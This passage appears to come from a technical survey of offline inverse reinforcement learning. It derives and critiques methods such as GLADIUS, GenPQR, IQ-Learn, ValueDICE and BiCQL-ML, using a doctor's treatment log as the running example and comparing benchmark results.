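Klein's first test used the Mountain Car task. The demonstrations began in one corner of the state space and contained 10, 30, 100 or 300 transitions. He trained a policy on each inferred reward, using 1,000 random five-step trajectories, and counted the steps each policy took to reach the goal from random starts. Over 100 repetitions, cascaded IRL clearly outperformed SCIRL with 10 transitions. With more data, the two performed about equally well and came close to the expert.

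On the simulated highway from the SCIRL experiments, the best policy for each reward was computed using the true dynamics. The two methods were indistinguishable with 9 expert transitions, and cascaded IRL had a small but statistically significant lead with 49 to 400. It also outperformed the classifier that supplied its scores, though the planner again used a model of the traffic that the classifier lacked.

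### The double-sampling problem

Cascaded IRL never revises $q$ after the classification step. An analyst who knows the reward of one action in each state, the anchor action, could instead fit $Q$ to the doctor's choices and the Bellman equation together, which would settle the level of the scores. An obvious way to enforce the Bellman equation is to minimize the square of the temporal-difference (TD) error,

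$$\delta_Q(s,a,s')=r(s,a)+\gamma V_Q(s')-Q(s,a),\qquad V_Q(s')=\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s',a').$$

The Bellman error is the average of $\delta_Q$ over next states, and it is zero at the right answer. As Kang explains, a single sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate of this average, but not of its square. For any random quantity, the mean square equals the squared mean plus the variance. With $s$ and $a$ fixed, only $V_Q(s')$ varies, so

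$$\mathbb E_{s'}\big[\delta_Q^2\big]=\big(\mathbb E_{s'}[\delta_Q]\big)^2+\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(V_Q(s')\mid s,a\big).$$

Minimizing the left-hand side therefore favours Q-functions that give similar values to all the possible next states, even if those states are very different. This is called the double-sampling problem because an unbiased estimate of the squared Bellman error would need two independent next states for the same state and action. A log of hospital decisions can't provide these because it has only one outcome per decision.

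In an example that shows the size of the bias, patients have only one treatment option at each of two decisions. The first decision gives a reward of 0 and leads to recovery or relapse with equal probability. The second gives a reward of 10 after recovery and 0 after relapse, and then the episode ends. With $\gamma=0.9$, the correct values are 4.5 at the start, 10 after recovery and 0 after relapse.

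If the two later values are $5+x$ and $5-x$, the second decisions contribute an average squared error of $(x-5)^2$, which is smallest at the correct $x=5$. The first decision adds $0.81x^2$ through the variance term, and the sum is smallest at $x=5/1.81\approx2.76$. The fitted values are therefore about 7.8 after recovery and 2.2 after relapse, and data from more patients would not change them.

Cascaded IRL avoids this bias because $q$ is fixed before the regression begins and the sampled value enters the target $\hat r_i$ unsquared.

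### GLADIUS

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, remove the bias by estimating the variance and subtracting it. The variance of $V_Q(s')$ is the smallest mean squared error that any single prediction $\zeta$ of it can achieve, so

$$\big(\mathbb E_{s'}[\delta_Q]\big)^2=\mathbb E_{s'}\big[\delta_Q^2\big]-\gamma^2\min_\zeta\mathbb E_{s'}\big[(V_Q(s')-\zeta)^2\big].$$

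Their algorithm, GLADIUS, learns $\zeta(s,a)$ as a second function alongside $Q$. Writing $\pi_Q$ for the soft-optimal policy that $Q$ implies, it solves

$$\min_Q\max_\zeta\ \frac1N\sum_i\Big[-\log\pi_Q(a_i\mid s_i)+\mathbf 1\{a_i=a_{s_i}\}\Big(\delta_Q^2-\gamma^2\big(V_Q(s_i')-\zeta(s_i,a_i)\big)^2\Big)\Big],$$

where $a_s$ is the anchor action in state $s$. The logarithm is the behaviour-cloning loss, and the rest enforces the Bellman equation where the reward is known. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step that improves $\zeta$ as a prediction of the next state's value and a gradient step on $Q$. At the end it computes $\hat r(s,a)=\hat Q(s,a)-\gamma\hat\zeta(s,a)$. It never estimates the transition probabilities. In the two-decision example, $\zeta=5$ cancels the $0.81x^2$ and restores the values 10 and 0.

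Kang and colleagues bound the error in $Q$, averaged over the expert's own states and actions, by a term of order $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ records plus an optimization error of order $T^{-1/4}$ after $T$ gradient steps in the best case. The proof assumes soft-optimality, a correct anchor reward, and a function class that contains the true $Q$. It also assumes that small changes to the parameters can move the predictions at all the logged points independently. This last condition prevents gradient descent from getting stuck at a poor solution, even though the objective is not convex. Linear functions with enough independent features satisfy it, as do sufficiently wide neural networks with high probability.

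The same condition can undo the correction when states are continuous. If each combination of state and treatment occurs only once, a $\zeta$ that flexible can match every observed $V_Q(s_i')$ exactly. The subtracted term is then zero, which leaves the biased squared TD error as the objective. A smaller network has to average over similar patients, which preserves the correction, but the convergence proof may no longer apply.

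The main experiments used Rust's bus-engine problem, with mileage on a scale from 1 to 20. A simulated manager either maintains the engine, at a cost equal to the mileage, or pays 5 to replace it and reset the mileage to 1. Under maintenance, mileage rises by 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. The discount factor is 0.95. Each trajectory had 100 decisions, and the network had two hidden layers of ten units. The scores are average percentage errors in the reward, weighted by how often the manager made each decision.

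| Method | 50 trajectories | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLADIUS | 3.44% | 0.52% | 0.12% |
| Rust's method, given the true dynamics and reward form | 3.62% | 0.71% | 0.40% |
| Maximum-likelihood IRL, given the same | 3.62% | 0.64% | 0.43% |
| Behaviour cloning | 80.55% | 72.17% | 46.45% |

GLADIUS surprisingly outperformed two methods that knew the transition probabilities and the form of the reward. The weighting explains much of this. With 1,000 trajectories, about 70% of the maintenance decisions were at mileage 1, where GLADIUS estimated the cost almost perfectly and Rust's method was about 1% off. At mileage 10, which never appeared in these records, the true reward was −10, while GLADIUS estimated −9.36 and Rust's method −10.12. Knowing that the cost was linear mattered most at mileages with no data, which a new policy might reach.

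Replacing the engine has a deterministic outcome, so if replacement is the anchor, as in Kang's lecture note, the squared TD error at the anchor needs no variance correction in the basic test. In that case, the results support combining the two losses but provide little evidence about whether the correction works. The cloning errors show the effect of leaving out the Bellman equation, because cloning alone does not determine the level of $Q$ in each state.

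In a harder version of the experiment, Kang and colleagues added up to 100 random variables that affected neither the reward nor the mileage. With 1,000 trajectories, the error rose from 1.24% with two such variables to 11.35% with 100. This is good evidence that the method tolerates irrelevant variables. The experiment does not test the convergence theorem, because the small network had far fewer parameters than the data had distinct states.

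They also compared how well GLADIUS and behaviour cloning imitate an expert. Any solution to their IRL problem also minimizes the cloning loss, but a policy that minimizes the cloning loss may not solve the IRL problem, so they predicted that cloning would do better. The results on three simulated control tasks were mixed. With one demonstration of a spacecraft landing task, GLADIUS earned 107% of the expert's average score and cloning earned 103%. With seven, GLADIUS earned 101% and cloning earned 106%. The standard deviations were 10 to 16 percentage points.

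### Inverse optimization

The classification step has a convex version. Inverse optimization, which Dimanidis and colleagues (2026) apply to offline learning, assumes that the expert minimizes some cost $F_\theta(s,a)=\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$ at each decision. It fits $\theta$ by minimizing the expert's total shortfall,

$$\sum_i\Big(F_\theta(s_i,a_i)-\min_aF_\theta(s_i,a)\Big).$$

The minimum of several linear functions is concave, so subtracting it gives a convex loss, whose local minima are all global. The analyst has to exclude $\theta=0$ because it fits every log perfectly.

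This recovers a policy rather than a reward. $F_\theta$ ranks the treatments in a given condition like a Q-function with the sign reversed, and adding any function of the condition to $F_\theta$ leaves the loss unchanged. Finding a reward would still require a Bellman equation and a normalization such as an anchor. Convexity makes the fit easier to compute but does not reduce the ambiguity in the reward.

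### Separating the classification from the Bellman equation

GLADIUS fits the policy and the Bellman equation together. Van der Laan, Kallus and colleagues separate them again in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025). Their method, GenPQR, also replaces the anchor action with a more general condition,

$$\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)=g(s).$$

The analyst chooses a reference policy $\mu$ and specifies its average reward $g(s)$ in each condition. In the anchor case, $\mu$ always picks the same treatment. If $\mu$ is uniform and $g=0$, the treatments' rewards sum to zero in each condition.

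The method first estimates $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ with any classifier that outputs probabilities. It then solves an ordinary Bellman equation for the reference policy, treating $\log\pi-g$ as the reward:

$$Q(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)-g(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim P,\ a'\sim\mu}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

With $W(s)=\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)Q(s,a)$, the reward is $r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-W(s)+g(s)$. Substituting the equation for $Q$ gives

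$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)-W(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[W(s')].$$

This is a shaped version of $\log\pi$, so it explains the doctor's behaviour exactly, and its average under $\mu$ is $g(s)$ as required.

One way to solve for $Q$ is repeated regression. Each round computes $\log\hat\pi(a_i\mid s_i)-g(s_i)+\gamma\sum_{a'}\mu(a'\mid s_i')\hat Q(s_i',a')$ for every record, using the previous round's $\hat Q$, and fits a new $\hat Q$ to these targets. Because the targets stay fixed during each regression, random variation in the next state averages out and there is no double-sampling bias. However, repeated regressions can be unstable. The guarantee requires that the chosen functions can closely approximate every round's target.

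How far errors spread depends on $\mu$. Measuring errors by their root mean square over the log, the bound is

$$\|r-\hat r\|\le\sqrt{C_{\mu/\pi}}\Big(\|Q-\hat Q\|+\Big(1+\frac{\gamma\sqrt{C_{\rm cov}}}{1-\gamma}\Big)\|\log\pi-\log\hat\pi\|\Big).$$

$C_{\mu/\pi}$ is the largest ratio of $\mu(a\mid s)$ to $\pi(a\mid s)$. $C_{\rm cov}$ multiplies it by two other ratios, which are finite only if the log covers the conditions that $\mu$ would produce in the long run and those conditions cover the next states in the log. With waiting as the anchor, the log would need to include patients in every condition that could follow from never treating anyone, and a hospital log is unlikely to do so.

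Even if those two ratios are 1, an anchor that the doctor chooses 4% of the time in some condition gives $C_{\mu/\pi}=C_{\rm cov}=25$. For $\gamma=0.9$, an error of 0.01 in the log-policy could then cause an error of 2.3 in the reward. If $\mu$ is the doctor's own policy and the logged data reflect its long-run behaviour, both constants are 1 and the same error contributes at most 0.1 to the reward error. Rare treatments also make the log-policy harder to estimate. If a treatment's true probability is 1% and the classifier estimates 0.2%, $\log\hat\pi$ is wrong by 1.6.

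The tests compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, a 2020 method that learns future values only from records of the anchor action. The simulated problem had continuous states, deterministic outcomes and an anchor action with zero reward, and both methods started from the same estimated policy. With 200 trajectories and the anchor action in 16% of records, the mean squared error in the reward over 100 runs was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and the anchor action in 25% of records, the errors were closer, at 0.60 and 0.70. When the number of actions rose to 40, anchor records became scarce and DeepPQR's error exceeded 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

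Another test replaced the assumed anchor with data. One sample held 2,500 trajectories of states and actions, which show how the reward varies between actions. A second sample held states and noisy reward measurements, without actions, which give the average reward $g(s)$ under the behaviour policy. With 20 actions and 5,000 trajectories in the second sample, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with an anchor. With only 100 trajectories in the second sample, the two errors were about equal.

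This would be an attractive way to set the level of the reward in a hospital, but it requires the recorded outcome to be what the doctor is trying to maximize. Survival alone would not be enough if the doctor also cares about side effects. The analyst would also need to know the entropy weight to put the inferred reward in the same units as the outcomes.

### Confidence intervals for what follows from the reward

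Comparing policies requires no normalization unless the dynamics or the discount factor change. Under fixed dynamics and the doctor's discount factor, shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, the average of $\Phi$ at admission. Differences in value between policies are therefore the same under every reward in the shaping family, including $\log\pi$. For example, if one policy scores −3 and another −5 when $\log\pi$ is the reward, the first is also better by 2 under the doctor's true reward, provided she is soft-optimal. A good behaviour clone therefore contains all the reward information needed to compare policies in the hospital that produced the log.

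Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) build on this result in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They derive confidence intervals for quantities that depend on the reward, such as the gain from a new policy, or the change in value if a hospital withdrew a treatment and the doctor adapted to the remaining options.

The obvious estimate inserts the fitted policy and dynamics into the formula for the quantity. Flexible classifiers smooth their predictions, which introduces a bias that can be larger than the sampling error, so ordinary intervals would be wrong. The correction adds an average over the log of

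$$\hat\alpha(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\hat\pi(a'\mid s)\,\hat\alpha(s,a')+\hat\beta(s,a,s'),$$

where $\alpha$ measures how sensitive the quantity is to the log-policy and $\beta$ does the same for the transition probabilities.

For example, suppose a doctor makes a single decision and treats half of her patients, and we want to estimate the value of always treating, with $\log\pi$ as the reward. The true value is $\log0.5=-0.693$. A classifier that estimates the treatment probability as 40% gives $\log0.4=-0.916$. Here $\hat\alpha$ is $1/0.4$ for treated patients and 0 for the rest, so the average correction is $0.5/0.4-1=0.25$. Adding it gives an estimate of −0.666, which reduces the error from 0.22 to 0.03.

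The correction generally leaves errors that depend on squares and products of the original errors. With $n$ trajectories, these remaining errors become negligible compared with sampling error if the errors in the estimated policy, dynamics and two sensitivities all shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. Van der Laan and colleagues estimate these four quantities on separate trajectories from those used for the correction. They prove that no regular estimator is more precise than the corrected one in large samples without further assumptions about the form of the reward.

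Their demanding coverage assumption requires a fixed minimum probability for every treatment in every condition, with similar minimums for how often each condition occurs and for every possible transition. Hospital practice violates this assumption whenever a drug is contraindicated or a condition is irreversible.

The intervals also account only for sampling error. If the assumed anchor reward is wrong, an interval for the reward of treatment can narrow around an incorrect value as the log grows.

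## Benchmark studies of rewards derived from value functions and classifiers

GenPQR first fits the doctor's policy and then solves a Bellman equation for the reward. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, combined the two steps by learning a single Q-function. Any Q-function implies a policy through the soft-optimal formula. It also implies a reward, through the soft Bellman equation with its terms rearranged:

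$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}[V_Q(s')],\qquad V_Q(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a).$$

Garg and colleagues proved that this identity pairs every Q-function with exactly one reward. An algorithm can therefore search over Q-functions instead of rewards without missing any candidate. It also avoids the usual inner loop of policy search, because the best policy for $r_Q$ follows directly from $Q$.

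### IQ-Learn

Under $r_Q$, the best policy's return plus entropy is simply the average of $V_Q$ over patients at admission, so the maximum-entropy objective no longer needs rollouts. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$ on squared rewards, it becomes

$$\max_Q\ \mathbb E_{d^E}[r_Q(s,a)]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_{s_0}[V_Q(s_0)]-\lambda\,\mathbb E_{d^E}[r_Q(s,a)^2].$$

The offline version simplifies further. Along the doctor's own trajectories, the discounted changes in $V_Q$ add up to its value at admission. Substituting them for the middle term gives

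$$\max_Q\ \mathbb E_{d^E}[Q(s,a)-V_Q(s)]-\lambda\,\mathbb E_{d^E}\big[(Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}[V_Q(s')])^2\big].$$

Since $Q(s,a)-V_Q(s)=\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)$, the first term is the behaviour-cloning objective. Offline IQ-Learn is thus behaviour cloning with a penalty on large implied rewards. Garg and colleagues note that it is similar to the regularized classifier of Piot and colleagues.

Only the penalty uses next states. If a treatment stabilizes a patient and the soft value of being stable is 5, the penalty pulls the treatment's Q-value toward 4.5 when $\gamma=0.9$. When the squared term is estimated from logged data, it has the double-sampling bias that GLADIUS was designed to remove. The offline test tasks were deterministic or nearly so, which would hide this bias.

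Kang shows that the cloning term is the same for every reward in the shaping family, so the penalty alone selects one.

For example, suppose the patient's condition never changes and the doctor chooses treatment A 90% of the time. If A's true reward is 10, B's must be 7.8. With a very light penalty, IQ-Learn gives A a reward of 0.22 and B a reward of −1.98. The difference is right, but the penalty shifts both rewards so that the doctor's average reward is zero. In the infinite-horizon model, this happens for any expert, because adding a constant to $Q$ shifts all the rewards without affecting the likelihood.

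A constant shift is harmless there, but the penalty also determines the rest of the potential, and it does not depend on which potential matches the doctor's values. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the dynamics, so they cannot simply be reused in a new environment.

The offline tests of IQ-Learn used Acrobot, Cartpole and LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Each method received between 1 and 15 expert trajectories, containing only every fifth or twentieth step, and ran with 10 random seeds. IQ-Learn outperformed behaviour cloning, ValueDICE, AVRIL and the energy-based method of Jarrett and colleagues. With one trajectory, it matched the expert on Acrobot and came close on Cartpole.

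An ablation suggests why IQ-Learn did better than cloning. When Garg and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0 on Cartpole, which removes the next state from the penalty, training became unstable and the policy's score decayed. With $\gamma=0.99$, training converged. The link between successive states therefore appears to help, at least on a task with little data. Their clearest illustration is a small problem where the demonstration never visited one of the states. IQ-Learn scored 100 and cloning 54, but this is weaker evidence for offline use because they ran the online version of IQ-Learn, which could visit the missing state and learn where its actions led.

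Good imitation does not show that the inferred reward is correct. On LunarLander, Garg and colleagues tested several penalties that each select a different reward, and three of them led to similar scores.

They also compared the rewards directly with the simulators' true rewards. The correlations were 0.99 on Cartpole and Hopper (a one-legged robot), 0.92 on LunarLander, 0.86 on HalfCheetah (a running robot), and 0.67 on the video game Pong. The Hopper figure is a correlation between episode totals. The Cartpole figure must be too, because Cartpole gives the same reward at every step and a step-by-step correlation would be undefined.

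Episode totals are a lenient test because in both tasks an episode ends when the pole or robot falls, so any reward that is usually positive gives longer episodes higher totals. HalfCheetah's 0.86 is more informative because its episodes all have the same length. On Hopper, even SQIL reached 0.72, although it trains on fixed labels of 1 for expert data and 0 for its own data.

### ValueDICE

Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, took a related route two years earlier. Their method, ValueDICE, looks for the policy whose occupancy measure is closest to the expert's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

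$$\mathrm{KL}(d^\pi\,\|\,d^E)=\mathbb E_{d^\pi}\Big[\log\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^E(s,a)}\Big].$$

Minimizing this is the same as maximizing return under the reward $\log\big(d^E(s,a)/d^\pi(s,a)\big)$. If a combination of condition and treatment makes up 2% of the doctor's decisions and 8% of the policy's, its reward is $\log(2/8)=-1.39$.

Estimating the ratio would normally require rollouts from $\pi$. ValueDICE avoids them by writing the log ratio $\log(d^\pi/d^E)$ as a Bellman difference, $\nu(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[\nu(s',a')]$, with the next treatment $a'$ drawn from $\pi$. The expectation over $d^\pi$ then collapses to one over initial states, as it did in IQ-Learn:

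$$\max_\pi\min_\nu\ \log\mathbb E_{d^E}\Big[e^{\nu(s,a)-\gamma\mathbb E[\nu(s',a')]}\Big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_{s_0,\,a_0\sim\pi}[\nu(s_0,a_0)].$$

The function $\nu$ acts as a Q-function for the log ratio, and the policy learns to choose actions with low $\nu$. ValueDICE never computes a reward explicitly.

The reward implied by ValueDICE would be a poor explanation of the doctor's behaviour. It measures the difference between her behaviour and the current policy's, so it changes whenever the policy does. If imitation succeeds perfectly, the two occupancy measures are equal and the reward is zero everywhere. IQ-Learn, by contrast, recovers a reward under which the learned behaviour is soft-optimal.

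The derivation also requires the log ratio to be bounded. It is infinite if the policy reaches a combination that the expert never reaches, which is the usual coverage problem.

Most of the reported ValueDICE results come from online training. In the main experiments, on simulated robots in MuJoCo, ValueDICE kept collecting transitions and gave them a 10% weight in the objective. In a separate offline test with one expert trajectory, it still outperformed behavioral cloning when Kostrikov and colleagues gave both methods the same regularization. With ten trajectories, cloning also recovered the expert's performance. ValueDICE therefore has at most a narrow advantage when data is scarce, and Li and colleagues, in the study Kang cites, dispute even that advantage.

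Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* that small batches give biased gradients because the objective takes logarithms and exponentials of averages. Kostrikov and colleagues had found this bias negligible, and an unbiased version that Garg and colleagues tried on LunarLander performed about as well as the original.

Sun and colleagues also object that the change of variables relies on an assumption about the data distribution that rarely holds during training, and this objection may matter more in practice. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) tested this by running ValueDICE on HalfCheetah with four sets of demonstrations, produced by different reinforcement-learning algorithms. ValueDICE's results varied with the source of the demonstrations, and it sometimes failed to learn the expert's policy.

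### BiCQL-ML

*BiCQL-ML*, from November 2025, returns to an explicit reward and adds conservatism. It trains a reward network $r_\theta$ and a Q-network in alternation.

1. Fit $Q$ to the current reward. On logged transitions, the algorithm minimizes
$$\tfrac12\big(Q(s,a)-r_\theta(s,a)-\gamma V_Q(s')\big)^2+\alpha\big(V_Q(s)-Q(s,a)\big),$$
using a slowly updated copy of the network for $V_Q(s')$.
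2. Fit the reward to the current $Q$. On expert transitions, it trains $r_\theta(s,a)$ to predict $Q(s,a)-\gamma V_Q(s')$.
3. Repeat both steps until they settle, then return the reward and $Q$.

The penalty in step 1 comes from conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method for known rewards. The penalty raises the Q-values of logged actions and lowers those of other actions. It is again the behaviour-cloning loss, since $V_Q(s)-Q(s,a)=-\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)$. If the log includes trainees' decisions, the penalty raises the Q-values of their treatments just as it does for the doctor's.

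The original plan for step 2 was to choose the reward that makes the expert's actions most likely. But with $Q$ held fixed, the likelihood does not depend on the reward, so the gradient is zero. The paper acknowledges this and uses the regression instead.

As a result, the conservative penalty affects the reward only indirectly. Suppose the log shows treatment A but never B in some condition, and both Q-values start at 0. With $\alpha=1$ and a step size of 0.1, the penalty moves them to 0.05 and −0.05. The regression then updates the reward for A, but it has no data on B, so the network extrapolates B's reward. A new policy trained on this reward could therefore favor B despite B's low Q-value.

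The two steps also do not resolve the shaping ambiguity. Suppose the log contains only the doctor's decisions and the networks can represent any function. If $Q$ reproduces her policy and the reward is $r_Q$, the average squared error in step 1 and the cloning loss are both at their minimum, and $r_Q$ already solves the regression in step 2, so neither $Q$ nor the reward changes. This is true of every reward in the shaping family, so which one training returns depends on the initialization.

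*BiCQL-ML* proves that the procedure converges to a unique solution, which seems to contradict this. The proof assumes that each round of updates brings any two rewards closer together, and it analyses the likelihood update that had to be dropped from the algorithm.

The BiCQL-ML paper reports learning curves for four MuJoCo robots, using 1 or 10 expert trajectories and 42 random seeds. The baselines were behaviour cloning, ValueDICE and DAC, an adversarial method that interacts with the environment. With one trajectory, BiCQL-ML had the highest return on Ant, Hopper and Walker, while ValueDICE did slightly better on HalfCheetah. With ten, BiCQL-ML matched or exceeded the baselines on all four robots, though ValueDICE was close on HalfCheetah and Hopper. The abstract refers to D4RL, a public collection of logged data from simulated control tasks, but the paper gives no D4RL scores.

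The cloning baseline looks weak. Even with ten trajectories, it stayed well below BiCQL-ML, whereas Kostrikov and colleagues found that cloning recovered the expert's performance from ten demonstrations from the same source. The baselines did not include IQ-Learn, which uses the same reward formula as BiCQL-ML.

The experiments trained a policy on the fixed inferred reward with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and measured progress in environment steps. Although the reward was inferred from a fixed log, the policy was trained by interacting with a simulator. The tests therefore show that the reward could guide a learner that can observe the consequences of its actions, but not how an offline learner would perform. The paper also doesn't compare the inferred rewards with the true ones.

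### Distributions of rewards

Since many rewards explain the same log, an analyst might prefer a method that returns a range of them. AVRIL, which Chan and van der Schaar introduced in 2021 and also applied to patient records, approximates a Bayesian posterior over rewards. One network outputs a normal distribution $q$ for the reward of each state and action, and another outputs $Q$. Training maximizes

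$$\sum_i\Big[\log\pi_Q(a_i\mid s_i)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid s_i,a_i)\,\|\,p\big)+\lambda\log q\big(Q(s_i,a_i)-\gamma Q(s_i',a_i')\mid s_i,a_i\big)\Big],$$

where $p$ is the prior and $a_i'$ the next logged action. The first term is behaviour cloning, the second keeps the reward distribution close to the prior, and the third makes it consistent with the change in $Q$ between successive decisions. AVRIL needs neither a dynamics model nor an inner planning loop.

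The spread of $q$ is hard to interpret as uncertainty. With a standard normal prior, $\lambda=0.5$ and a treatment for which the change in $Q$ is always 0, the best-fitting variance is 0.5 whether the log contains ten such records or ten thousand, because the second and third terms both count once per record. A real posterior would narrow where the data are informative and stay wide along the shaping directions. Shaping also moves the rewards of many states together, which separate distributions for each state and action can't represent. The comparison in which IQ-Learn outperformed AVRIL scored only the policies, not how well either method represents uncertainty.

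*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) models a reward that varies from one occasion to the next, as the benefit of a treatment might, whereas AVRIL uses a distribution to represent the analyst's uncertainty about a single true reward. According to its ICML 2026 summary, the newer method compares the expert's and learner's whole distributions of outcomes, rather than just their averages, and can learn policies that avoid risk.

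This requires more information from the demonstrations. If a doctor cares only about average results, she is indifferent between a treatment that always yields 0 and one that yields +1 or −1 with equal probability, so her choices don't show how widely the results vary. If she avoids the second treatment, she may dislike risk or think its average result is worse. Distinguishing these explanations requires an assumption about her attitude to risk or the shape of the reward distribution.

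In one experiment, the researchers inferred rewards from the spontaneous behaviour of mice and checked them against recordings of dopamine, a brain chemical that carries reward-related signals. The average inferred and measured rewards had a correlation of around 0.3, which corresponds to about 9% of the variance. The distributions of inferred rewards were also closer in shape to the dopamine signal than those from a Bayesian IRL baseline.

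The measurement did not come from the behaviour the method was fitting, which is rare in this field. But the correlation is modest, and dopamine may not be the quantity a mouse maximizes. The match in shape is even weaker evidence, because the researchers chose skewed distributions based on earlier findings that dopamine signals are skewed.

### Labelling transitions by resemblance to the expert

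A simpler approach sets the reward for each logged transition by how much it resembles expert data, which requires no Bellman equation. The analyst then trains an ordinary offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the labelled log.

Offline Reinforced Imitation Learning (ORIL), from 2020, uses a classifier for the scoring. An ordinary classifier would treat all auxiliary records as bad examples, including those in which a trainee did exactly what the doctor would have done. According to Jarboui and Perchet, ORIL instead uses a positive-unlabelled loss, which allows for expert-like transitions among the auxiliary records. If a fraction $\eta$ of them is expert-like, the ideal classifier gives a record $x$ the score

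$$D(x)=\frac{\eta\,p_E(x)}{p_U(x)},$$

where $p_E$ and $p_U$ are its frequencies in the expert and auxiliary data. With $\eta=0.2$, a decision that makes up 10% of the doctor's records and 4% of the trainees' scores 0.5. An ideal ordinary classifier would rank decisions in the same order, since its score also rises with $p_E/p_U$. The correction matters with limited data, when a flexible network could memorize which file each record came from and mark down good trainee decisions.

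Jarboui and Perchet object that ORIL, which fixes its reward before training any policy, does not solve the IRL problem. Their method restores the usual IRL loop by training a generator to produce the states and actions that the current policy would reach. The method relies on an offline learner that uses a dynamics model.

Other researchers replace the classifier with a distance, often using optimal transport. This method matches the states of a logged trajectory to those of a demonstration to minimize the total distance, giving equal weight to every state within each trajectory. The reward for each logged state is the negative of its share of that distance.

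Dong, Omori and Ross (2026), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, asked whether optimal transport is necessary for assigning rewards. They compared optimal transport, and a version that accounts for the order of events, with two simpler rules. Min-Dist uses the distance to the nearest expert state, and Seg-Match does the same but considers only expert states at the same stage of the trajectory.

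Suppose a single number describes a patient's condition, the demonstration goes from 0 to 10, and a logged patient goes from 0 to 1. Min-Dist gives rewards of 0 and −1. Optimal transport has to match the second state with 10, so it gives 0 and −4.5, which penalizes the patient for not reaching the second expert state. Seg-Match gives 0 and −9. For a patient who went from 10 to 0, Min-Dist and ordinary optimal transport would both give a perfect score of 0, while Seg-Match would give −10 at each step.

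For each of 23 D4RL datasets, Dong and colleagues took the trajectory with the highest true return as the demonstration and removed the rewards from the log. They then used each rule to label the log with new rewards and trained several offline learners on it. IQL avoids evaluating actions outside the log, while ReBRAC and TD3+BC penalize actions that differ from the logged ones. The table shows average scores on the nine MuJoCo datasets, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

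| Offline learner | Optimal transport | Ordered transport | Seg-Match | Min-Dist | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 73.5 | 77.3 | 78.7 | 75.5 | 78.8 |
| TD3+BC | 70.1 | 71.9 | 66.6 | 66.9 | 75.9 |
| ReBRAC, default settings | 81.0 | 81.3 | 75.6 | 83.2 | – |
| ReBRAC, tuned | 83.6 | 84.3 | 84.3 | 84.2 | 88.5 |

Optimal transport was never the best rule in this table, and the ranking changed with the learner. Seg-Match came first with IQL and last with TD3+BC and untuned ReBRAC. These results use cosine distance. When Dong and colleagues switched to Euclidean distance with IQL, ordinary optimal transport moved from last place to first.

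More demonstrations did not always improve scores. With IQL and up to 20 demonstrations, scores fell for the two rules that ignore order but not for the two that account for it. Dong and colleagues attribute the decline to matches between different stages of different demonstrations.

None of these labels is designed to represent what the expert wants. In a hospital, they would reward conditions that resemble those of the doctor's patients without indicating how she weighs recovery against kidney risk.

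### Whether the reward or the policy step produces high returns

The benchmark returns for IQ-Learn and ValueDICE come from policies that the methods learn directly. IQ-Learn derives its policy from $Q$, and ValueDICE trains one alongside $\nu$. No new policy is trained on the inferred reward in these tests, so high returns are evidence only of good imitation.

BiCQL-ML optimizes its reward, but it doesn't compare different rewards while keeping the policy step fixed. On three of its four robots, episodes end when the robot falls, so even a constant positive reward would encourage the robot to stay upright. Controls with uninformative rewards can measure how much of the score comes from such effects.

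The results from Dong and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of the reward labels from that of the learner. Replacing IQL with tuned ReBRAC added about 10 points to the score for optimal transport, while the four labelling rules differed by less than 1 point under tuned ReBRAC. On one HalfCheetah dataset with Seg-Match rewards, ReBRAC scored 2 at its default settings and 44 after tuning. In two large mazes with the true reward, TD3+BC scored 0 and IQL scored about 46. A low return can therefore result from the choice of learner, and a high one may be largely due to tuning. The tuning also used scores from the simulator, which an analyst with only a log would not have.

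The reward still matters. With IQL, Seg-Match appeared to be as good as the true reward, but tuned ReBRAC scored about 4 points higher with the true reward than with any of the labels. On the same HalfCheetah dataset, ReBRAC scored 66 with the true reward and at most 51 with the labels. The defect in Seg-Match's reward was not visible with IQL because IQL, the weaker learner, did not take advantage of the better true reward.

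Dong and colleagues also tested the rules online, on nine robot-arm tasks where the agent had to collect its own data. Min-Dist, which had performed well offline, had a success rate of zero on every task, while the ordered rules succeeded on many. The tasks and the learner were different from those in the offline tests, so the comparison is not exact, but Min-Dist is clearly flawed because an agent that never leaves the demonstration's first state gets the highest possible reward at every step. An offline learner that stays close to logged behaviour has less opportunity to exploit this flaw, so a good offline score does not show that the reward is safe for a policy with more freedom.

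## Benchmark studies of conservative rewards

CLARE, a conservative method by Yue and colleagues, lowers the inferred reward where data are sparse. It identifies these regions with a learned dynamics model, so it can penalize states that never appear in the dataset.

### Ordinary IRL inside a learned model

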